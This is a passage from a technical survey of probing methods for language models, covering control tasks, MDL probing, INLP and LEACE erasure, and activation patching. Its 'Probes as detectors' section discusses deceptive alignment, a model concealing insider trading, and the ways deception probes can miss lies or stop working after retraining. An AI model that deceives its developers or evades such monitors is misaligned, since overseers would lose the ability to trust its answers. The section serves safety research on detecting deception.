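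The control task is also supposed to measure the probe, but Li and colleagues found that it partly measures the representation. Their two-layer probe learned 69.6% of the random labels from pretrained GPT-2 but only 45.7% from GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, these figures would be equal. Pretraining evidently makes words easier for the probe to recognise, which raises control accuracy and lowers selectivity.

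They encountered this while testing a method without a separate classifier. They trained a short series of vectors, placed it before the text, and had GPT-2 itself predict the label. This method got 13.1% of part-of-speech tags right on GPT-2 with random weights, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, and 94.3% on the pretrained model. It was the best of their three methods when judged against the untrained network, but it had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the two-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe.

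Many researchers now report either a control task or an untrained network as a baseline, depending on what the task allows. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven models on six languages and built a control task for part-of-speech tagging. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family is poorly represented in the models' training data. For recognising names, they used untrained networks because a name can span several words and there is no obvious way to give such a span a random label. They also used an untrained network for news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text. Some layers did worse than the untrained network on Luganda news topics, and Aduah and Meyer could not explain why.

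### The argument for the most powerful probe

These results seem to favour weak probes. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train if they want to find out how much information a representation contains about a property.

Let *T* be a word's part of speech and *R* its vector. The entropy H(*T*) is the average number of bits needed to state the tag, and H(*T*|*R*) is the number still needed by someone who already knows the vector. The information that the vector provides is the difference:

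I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T*|*R*)

H(*T*|*R*) depends on the true probabilities of the tags, which nobody knows. A probe supplies estimated probabilities *q*, and its average loss on a large sample of new words is

average of −log₂ *q*(*t*|*r*) = H(*T*|*R*) + estimation error

The estimation error is never negative, so apart from chance variation in the sample, a probe can underestimate the information in a vector but can't overestimate it. The most accurate probe therefore gives the closest estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the tags or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict tags from the vectors only if the vectors contain information about them.

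BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing can lose information but never add any, a result known as the data-processing inequality. So the vectors can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They also contain no less, as long as BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences or positions. With hundreds of continuous numbers per vector, such a coincidence is practically impossible if we ignore rounding. Each vector therefore identifies its sentence, and we could in principle infer from it anything we could infer from the sentence.

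Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a property of language, not of BERT. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, provided it also represents different sentences differently. By this measure, BERT would contain as much grammar before training as after it, so the measure can't answer the question of what BERT has learned.

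A probe can still measure how easy the information is to extract. A sentence determines its parse tree, but finding the tree takes a lot of computation, and a good representation may make most of that computation unnecessary. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

They did propose a baseline of their own, which they call a control function. A control function *c* takes the vector and throws part of its information away. Theirs works out which word the vector belongs to and returns a context-free vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in this step:

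gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T*|*c*(*R*)) − H(*T*|*R*)

The gain measures how much a word's context adds to what the word alone reveals about its tag. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Context-free vectors from fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's left 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish its estimated gain was −4.2%. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two linked words, the gain was positive in every language but never above about 12%.

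A true gain can't be negative, since BERT's vector also identifies the word. The negative figures mean that the probes extracted less from BERT's vector than from a simpler one, even though Pimentel and colleagues had searched for the best probe. Some of their treebanks were very small, with about 3,000 training words for Marathi. This weakens the practical side of their argument, because with limited data even the best available probe partly measures how easy the information is to learn.

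They also object to control tasks themselves. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great deal of it, including its words.

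The two sides may differ less in practice than they seem to. Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz found in 2020 that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. This is plausible, since both subtract an estimate of how well a probe could do given only the identity of the words. The two sides still disagree about what it means for a vector to encode a property.

### Measuring ease with code length

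Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from vectors. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the same vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, but only Alice has the labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier it is to learn the labels from the vectors, the shorter her message can be.

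If Alice and Bob share a model that gives a label the probability *p*, she can send Bob the label in −log₂ *p* bits with an efficient code. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A perfectly trained probe would make the message very short, but Bob doesn't have the probe, and sending him its weights would take bits too.

The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed, and divide the data into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*. For the first block there is no trained probe yet, so Alice treats all *K* possible labels as equally likely and spends log₂ *K* bits on each. Bob now has these labels as well, and both train the same probe θ₁ on them. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the second block. Once Bob has decoded it, both train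 a new probe θ₂ on the first two blocks, and so on. Adding up the cost of all the blocks gives

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*_θᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *j* runs over the labels in block *i* + 1. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap.

This example uses 16 words with four possible labels, sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Treating all labels as equally likely throughout would take 2 bits per word, or 32 bits in total. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity every correct label in a block has the same probability.

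| Block | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 words) | no probe yet: 4 × 2 = 8 bits | no probe yet: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| 2 (4 words) | probability 1/2: 4 × 1 = 4 bits | probability 1/4: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| 3 (8 words) | probability 0.8: 8 × 0.32 = 2.6 bits | probability 1/2: 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | 14.6 bits | 24 bits |

Suppose that after training on all 16 words, both probes give every correct label a probability of 0.9. Their final accuracy is the same, and Alice could use the finished probes to send the labels in 2.4 bits on either task. The other 12.2 bits for the real task and 21.6 for the control task are needed because the probes had to learn the tasks, and final accuracy doesn't measure this difference.

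Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the larger of the multilayer probes, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

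On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels is nearly twice as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy failed to distinguish the tasks correctly for eight of them, whereas the real task had the shorter code in all ten. Code length was also more stable across random seeds. The probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 with one seed and on layer 2 with another, but the ranking by code length stayed the same.

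A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits than they save. It cut the hidden layers from 1,000 units to between 33 and 75 for the real task, and to between 137 and 481 for the control task. The method thus finds a small probe automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang chose the size by hand.

Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, a probe was 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on a version with random layers above the trained word vectors. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the first and 294,000 for the second. The pattern was similar for six other tasks, with an exception in coreference. The variational code for coreference was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits) than for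 ELMo's trained second layer (56,800 bits), although the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

### Properties that go together

ELMo's first layer scores better than its second for parts of speech when measured by code length, but worse when measured by selectivity. Both results can be right, because anything that makes the tags easier to learn shortens the code, including information about the word's identity. The control task needs a longer code in the higher layers, which suggests that word identity becomes harder to read there. Neither measure directly shows what information a vector contains about a word's tag beyond what could be predicted from the word alone.

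John Hewitt and three colleagues proposed conditional probing in 2021 to measure what a model's vector adds to baseline information, such as the identity of the word. One probe gets only the baseline, another gets the baseline and the vector together, and their scores are compared. Comparing the baseline probe with one that gets only the vector can understate what the vector adds. Suppose that a probe gets 90% of tags right from word identity and another gets 92% right from the vector, a difference of 2 points. The two probes may make different mistakes, so a probe with both inputs might reach 96%, which would mean that the vector adds 6 points. With a perfect probe, both comparisons would give the same answer, because the vector already identifies the word. Real probes can fail to find that information, so it helps to supply it separately.

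Conditional probing still examines one property at a time, and its scores for different properties aren't on a common scale. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the speech model wav2vec2, where probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over the classes. The higher score doesn't mean that speaker identity matters more to the representation, because the two tasks have different labels and differ in difficulty.

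Their encoding probe works in the other direction. It takes a list of known properties and predicts the model's vector from them, using a form of linear regression. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the prediction misses:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

Shen and colleagues first fit the probe with all the properties, then remove one group and fit it again. If the remaining properties can make up for the missing group, UV hardly changes. If UV rises, the group contributed something the others could not. In the basic version of wav2vec2, removing the speech sounds raised UV more than removing the speaker did, although the speaker had been easier to decode.

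For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts and two groups of properties. The lexical group was a context-free fastText vector for each word. The syntactic group contained the word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to its head, its depth in the parse tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the length of the sentence. Removing either group increased the unexplained variance at every layer, and removing the lexical group increased it more. Both effects were larger than in the speech models. They conclude that the syntax that researchers decode from BERT can't be entirely a by-product of which words occur.

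The lexical group's greater contribution is less certain, because the group had 100 dimensions and larger groups can explain more variance simply by being larger. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors to 25 dimensions in a test on wav2vec2, only about 57% of their contribution remained. The syntactic group includes the word's position, which BERT's starting vectors already contain, so some of its apparent contribution may be due to word order alone. The reported results don't separate the two. The probe is also linear, and like the others it can't show whether BERT uses any of this information.

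### Flexible maps and models that describe activations

Newer methods have the same problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple causal model of how a network might solve a task, for example by identifying whether the subject is singular or plural and then choosing the verb form. They then look for a map between the network's internal states and the model's variables, and test it by intervening on the states. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex map can match almost any network, even one with random weights, to the desired causal model. So adding interventions doesn't solve the problem if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Barez and colleagues suspect that small test sets are part of the cause, since a complex map is more likely to fit a few cases by chance.

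Other researchers have replaced the probe with a whole language model that describes internal vectors (often called activations) in words. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies a vector from one run of a model into another. The second run's prompt repeats a few words, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135", and ends with a placeholder. The copied vector replaces the model's own vector at the placeholder, and the next word the model produces serves as a description of the copied vector. The model never learned to interpret copied vectors, so the description can lose or distort the information in them.

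LatentQA addresses this by training a language model on examples that each contain a vector, a question about it and the correct answer. In one example, the vector comes from a model that has just processed an instruction to sound briefly triumphant, the question is how the assistant writes its replies, and the answer mentions its self-assurance. If the examples are too few or too similar, the trained model may memorise superficial links between vectors and answers. Two later systems, Predictive Concept Decoders and Activation Oracles, use more varied training data to reduce this risk.

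Even with more variety, a describing model can take another shortcut by reconstructing the first model's input and answering from that text. Given a vector from "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", it might recover the sentence and correctly report that the subject is singular. It could do this using its own knowledge of English, even if the first model had never identified the subject. According to Barez and colleagues, two studies from 2026 found this failure to be severe and common in existing systems.

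This difficulty follows from Pimentel and colleagues' argument. If a vector identifies its sentence, a powerful enough probe can extract everything the sentence implies, and a pretrained language model used as a probe is far more powerful than any in the earlier experiments. It also has its own knowledge of the language, so a control task with random labels would not show how much of an answer came from that knowledge. A better comparison would be a second language model given only the original text. If it answers the questions equally well, the answers are no evidence that the describing model got anything from the vector beyond what was in the text.

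## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Even a probe that adds nothing of its own can only show that a property is decodable. The next questions are whether networks keep information that doesn't help with their task, and how BERT's predictions change when researchers delete or alter information inside it.

### A property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, a task for which one grammatical property was useless. Given two sentences, the network classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. For example, "The boy held something" follows from "The boy held the keys".

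They started from MultiNLI, a collection with 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They call the result a control dataset. Tense never varies in it, so knowing the tense can't help a network choose between the three answers. They made two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full collection.

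The networks were simpler than BERT. One type added up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the others were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word in both directions. A probe then predicted each property from the sentence vectors. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not reappear in its test sentences, so memorising them would not have helped. The table gives the probe's accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its vectors, compared with 50% for guessing.

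| Property | Varied in the network's training data (%) | Constant in the network's training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging network with random word vectors instead and trained it on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and networks trained from random vectors also gave similar scores whether or not tense had varied.

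A network that has only seen the past tense may have had no reason to discard tense. A second experiment, with strings of letters, avoids this problem. The second string in a pair "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter, either *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* later in half the strings at random. The presence of a *c* therefore varied but was unrelated to the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task just as well but retained less information about the *c*, so spare capacity is probably part of the explanation.

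These results don't show how much information BERT contains but doesn't use. Almost any property of a sentence might help to predict a missing word, so it is hard to build a control dataset for BERT's own training task. Researchers have intervened on the trained model instead.

### Deleting a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information from its vectors should make its predictions worse. They deleted it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method first developed to remove bias from representations.

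The method begins with an ordinary linear probe. Suppose it separates singular from plural nouns with a weight vector *w*, scaled to length 1. The score *w* · *h* measures how far a noun's vector *h* extends in the "plural" direction, and projection subtracts exactly that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

The new vector always has a score of 0, because *w* · *h*′ = *w* · *h* − *w* · *h*. For a probe with several labels and a weight matrix *W*, the equivalent step is *h*′ = (*I* − *W*⁺*W*)*h*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. This removes every direction the probe uses.

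Here is an invented example in two dimensions, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Word | Vector | Probe's score | Vector after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| boy | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

The old probe can no longer tell the words apart, but their vectors still differ. Both lie on one line through the origin, "keys" at distance 1 and "boy" at distance 2. If plural nouns generally end up closer to the origin, a new probe can learn to separate them from singular nouns. INLP therefore trains another probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction, and repeats until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, a second round would reduce both vectors to zero and delete everything else they contained. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so each round removes a smaller share of them,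 but it still risks removing unrelated information.

Elazar and colleagues passed the projected vectors from BERT's last layer to its output layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the original vectors. In the results below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

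| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to the head | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
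| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of unused information. A probe finds them fairly easily, yet removing them slightly improves word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end. The 87-point drop from removing grammatical relations is much weaker evidence that the model uses them than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions at random causes almost as large a drop.

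In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted labels by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each projected vector. They then retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. Deleting the relations had evidently also deleted other useful information.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09 in absolute value, *p* = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property later. The results for phrase boundaries support this conclusion better than the correlation does, because the correlation doesn't account for the fact that removing more directions does more damage whatever they contain. If we subtract the random-removal damage in the table, the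 correlation between probe accuracy and the remaining effect rises to about 0.58. With only six properties, this could still be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

When the word is masked, as in most of BERT's training, BERT predicts it with 57.0% accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers this to 33.3%, while removing random directions instead lowers it only to 54.6%. Accuracy falls from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". The uneven losses make sense, because knowing that a gap needs a conjunction leaves very few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun.

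### Testing the order of the layers again

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one intermediate layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. This gave them a new test of the claim that BERT's layers follow the traditional order, from parts of speech to meaning.

When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information reduced word accuracy most at layer 11, by 41.0 points, although Tenney and colleagues had used probes to place parts of speech in the early layers. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, which fits their order better. When the word was masked, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12 for parts of speech, at layer 4 for named entities, and at layers 5 to 7 for phrase boundaries. A probe could identify a masked word's part of speech accurately only near the end of the network, so the layers where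 the probe scored best were not always those where removal did the most damage.

No simple sequence of stages fits both sets of results. The comparison with the original study is also inexact, because Tenney and colleagues mainly examined the larger BERT. The results also depend heavily on whether the word is masked. If it is, the network has to work out the word's identity from context, rather than mostly preserving the identity of a visible word until the output.

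Later layers often restored what INLP had removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their normal accuracy. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can read, and BERT's nonlinear layers can turn what remains back into a form such a probe can read. A small drop in word-prediction accuracy may therefore mean that the deletion failed, not that BERT had no use for the property.

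### Damage to the wrong property

A large drop in performance can also mislead. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can damage a model that never used the deleted property.

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a classifier predicts people's professions from two-dimensional vectors, in which one number encodes profession and the other gender. The classifier uses only the profession number. To remove gender, INLP trains a gender probe. Ideally the probe would use only the gender number, but INLP's type of probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If those examples differ in profession as well as gender, tilting the boundary increases the distance. The researchers prove that the probe will then use both numbers, even if gender alone would give it perfect accuracy.

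Suppose the tilted probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier assigns people to one of two professions according to whether their first number is positive. Two people of the same profession but different gender have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projection turns these into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now assigns the first person to the wrong profession. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. Removing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they rarely coincide with the profession direction.

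Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in classifiers built on RoBERTa. In MultiNLI's sentence pairs, words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common when the second sentence contradicts the first. The researchers trained a classifier to detect contradictions using data in which the presence of such words never varied, so it could not learn to rely on them. They then used INLP to remove the information about negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance.

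This is a serious problem for studies of grammar, because grammatical properties rarely vary independently. A word's part of speech, for example, correlates with its frequency and its position in the sentence.

### Copies of the same information

Deleting information can also fail to reveal that a model uses it when the sentence or the network contains that information more than once. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the form "holds" also indicates that "boy" is singular. If someone deletes number only from the vector for "boy", BERT may still predict "goes" from "holds", even if it normally uses the noun.

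Copies can also form inside the network, as apparently happened in Lasri and colleagues' experiments, where the noun's number had reached other positions by layer 9. To remove these copies too, researchers have to delete the information at several positions or layers, but INLP removes too many dimensions for that to work well.

### Smaller deletions

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes far fewer dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) based the method on a theorem that the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector.

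A linear probe's average output for plural nouns equals its output for the average plural noun. The usual loss functions are convex, so its average loss on plural nouns can't be lower than the loss at that average output. The same is true for singular nouns. So if singular and plural nouns have the same average vector, the probe can do no better than giving the same answer for every noun.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

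*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of the vectors, and *W* is now a matrix that rescales them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the directions correlated with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes all the linear information about the labels in one step. For a property with two values, this removes a single dimension.

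Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags and visible words. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8. The peak at layer 6 was therefore probably a side effect of removing so many dimensions. The importance of layer 11 agrees with Elazar and colleagues' result for visible words.

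In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the main experiment for three properties. The table again shows word accuracy, which starts at 94.1%.

| Property | INLP (%) | Random, same number as INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random, same number as LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
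| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, two of the three properties failed the basic control, since removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. One of these, the set of 45 part-of-speech tags, had passed in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance elements in INLP, which removed 765 directions in their run and 585 in the original. With LEACE, all three properties passed, but the effects were much smaller. Deleting grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points in the original study and 7 points here. A simpler method based on differences between class averages gave similar results to LEACE. These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say the results were similar in other runs.

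So BERT does seem to use parts of speech and grammatical relations to predict words, but the original figures greatly exaggerated how much. The smaller figures aren't exact measures of use either, because LEACE only deletes linear information. Suppose one of a vector's numbers is −2 or 2 for singular nouns, and −1 or 1 for plural nouns. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would leave the number unchanged, but a nonlinear layer could separate the nouns perfectly by ignoring the sign.

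*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score may still rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance. LEACE also doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties, since it removes any feature that helps a linear probe predict the label, whatever else that feature is for. SPLINCE, a successor, limits this damage by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the labels of the main task, but the researcher must specify in advance which other information to protect.

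Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, which also stops later layers from restoring linear information or relying on linear copies of it. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information this way from several left-to-right models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so researchers using only that method would have estimated a much heavier reliance on parts of speech.

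The results for another family of models, Pythia, are harder to interpret. After LEACE, the 12-billion-weight version had a loss of 3.20, worse than the 2.66 for predictions based only on how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the erasure probably damaged something else in Pythia too.

### Swapping instead of deleting

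Activation patching avoids deletion by copying part of the model's internal state from one input to another. Take "The boy near the keys [gap] old" and "The boys near the keys [gap] old", with BERT's mask token in the gap. The first sentence needs "is" and the second "are". A patching experiment runs as follows:

1. Run BERT on both sentences and save the vectors from every layer.
2. Run it on the first sentence again, but at one layer replace the vector for "boy" with the saved vector for "boys".
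3. Let the remaining layers run and see how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

Let *m* be log P("is") − log P("are"). Suppose *m* is 4 for the singular sentence, −4 for the plural one, and −2 after the swap. The effect is then

(4 − (−2)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

so this single vector accounts for three quarters of the difference between the sentences. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where the information that determines the verb is located at each stage. Researchers can also swap smaller components, such as the output of one attention head.

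Deleting information tests whether the model still works without it, while swapping tests whether changing the information changes the answer. Suppose BERT defaulted to "is" when it had no information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Deleting grammatical number from "boy" would then leave the correct answer unchanged, so an experiment with only singular subjects would make number appear irrelevant. Swapping singular for plural could still change the answer to "are".

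A swapped vector also comes from a real sentence, whereas deletion may produce a vector unlike any that BERT normally computes. But swapping transfers everything that differs between the two vectors. With "boy" and "boys" that is mostly number, but with "boy" and "keys" it would include the meanings of the words. The two sentences therefore have to match as closely as possible. A narrower version changes only the probe's direction:

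*h*′ = *h* + (*w* · *h*_other − *w* · *h*) *w*

In the two-dimensional example above, giving "boy" the score of "keys" moves it from (1, −2) to (2.8, 0.4) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. This swap depends on the probe having found the right direction, so Kumar and colleagues' objection applies here too. Redundant copies also remain a problem, because a copy that still encodes "singular" may outweigh the swapped one.

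### What the prediction loss is sensitive to

Patching makes a large change to a vector, but one can also calculate the effect of a very small change. The gradient of the prediction loss at a given layer points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest if the vector moved that way. If the loss hardly changes when the vector moves along a probe's directions, the information there has little immediate effect on prediction.

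Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much of this sensitivity falls within the directions that a probe uses. If *g* is the gradient for one token, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's directions, the share is

π = Σ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ‖*g*‖²

with both sums running over many tokens. A random set of *k* directions in a *d*-dimensional space would receive a share of *k*/*d* on average, so they calculate log₂(π / (*k*/*d*)). If 10 directions out of 1,000 receive 4% of the total instead of the expected 1%, the value is log₂ 4 = 2. They subtract the value for a probe trained on random labels and call the result Concept Energy.

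One study followed 12 properties through 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order depends partly on which peak is counted. The stage at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in selectivity for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

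Their results for token frequency bear more directly on whether the model uses what a probe finds. Early in training, the smaller model's predictions move towards the overall token frequencies, and they are closest at step 256. The predictions then move away from those frequencies as the model makes better use of context, but a probe can still read token frequency from the vectors about as well as before. So a property can remain easy to decode while the model's output follows it less closely.

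Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a property. The probe's directions may contain correlated features. Sensitivity to a tiny change also doesn't show what would happen if the property were absent, which researchers still have to test by intervening.

### Probes as detectors

Whether the model uses the information matters less if the aim is detection. A company that wants to catch deceptive answers from a chatbot needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception, and such a signal may be useful even if it plays no part in producing the answer.

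Barez and colleagues list monitoring as one possible safety use of research on model internals. They argue that behavioural tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A probe might provide evidence missing from the model's answers.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in a Llama chat model. One of their training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic situations, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive answers well, but the researchers did not consider them reliable enough for a robust defence.

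How well such a probe works on unfamiliar data depends on what it has learned to recognise. If most deceptive answers in its training data come after an instruction to lie, it may partly detect the instruction. It would then miss a model that lies without being told to, and might wrongly flag a model that refuses such an instruction. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can pick up a correlated feature even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy, which gives a reason to expect this problem even when the model represents deception clearly.

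They also propose a way to measure the problem, which is to test a classifier on the cases where the usual correlation fails. Here, those would be lies without an instruction and honest answers despite one. The spuriousness score compares accuracy on these cases with that of a classifier trained on data without the correlation:

ψ = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier|

If the probe gets 60% of these cases right and the clean classifier 80%, ψ is 0.25. Despite this weakness, the probe could easily score well on ordinary test data, because such cases are rare there.

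Deception may be rare, which would make false alarms a problem. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The probe could still help select answers for a closer check, but a single flag would be weak evidence of deception.

Whether the model uses a signal matters again if the model changes. If a signal plays no part in the model's answers, further training could remove it, and a probe that relied on it might stop working with no visible change in the model's behaviour. A signal that the model needs in order to deceive would probably be harder to remove, but training could still move it to directions that the old probe doesn't read.

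## What do tests of behaviour show about grammar and meaning?

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of a probe learning the task itself. The hard part is choosing the sentences, because a model can often predict the right word without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### A noun between subject and verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used sentences of this kind to find out whether networks with no built-in grammar learn to follow the structure of a sentence. A left-to-right language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It passes if

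P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") > P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet")

Neither probability has to be high. The item counts as correct if the model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", even if it assigns "that" or "were" a much higher probability than either.

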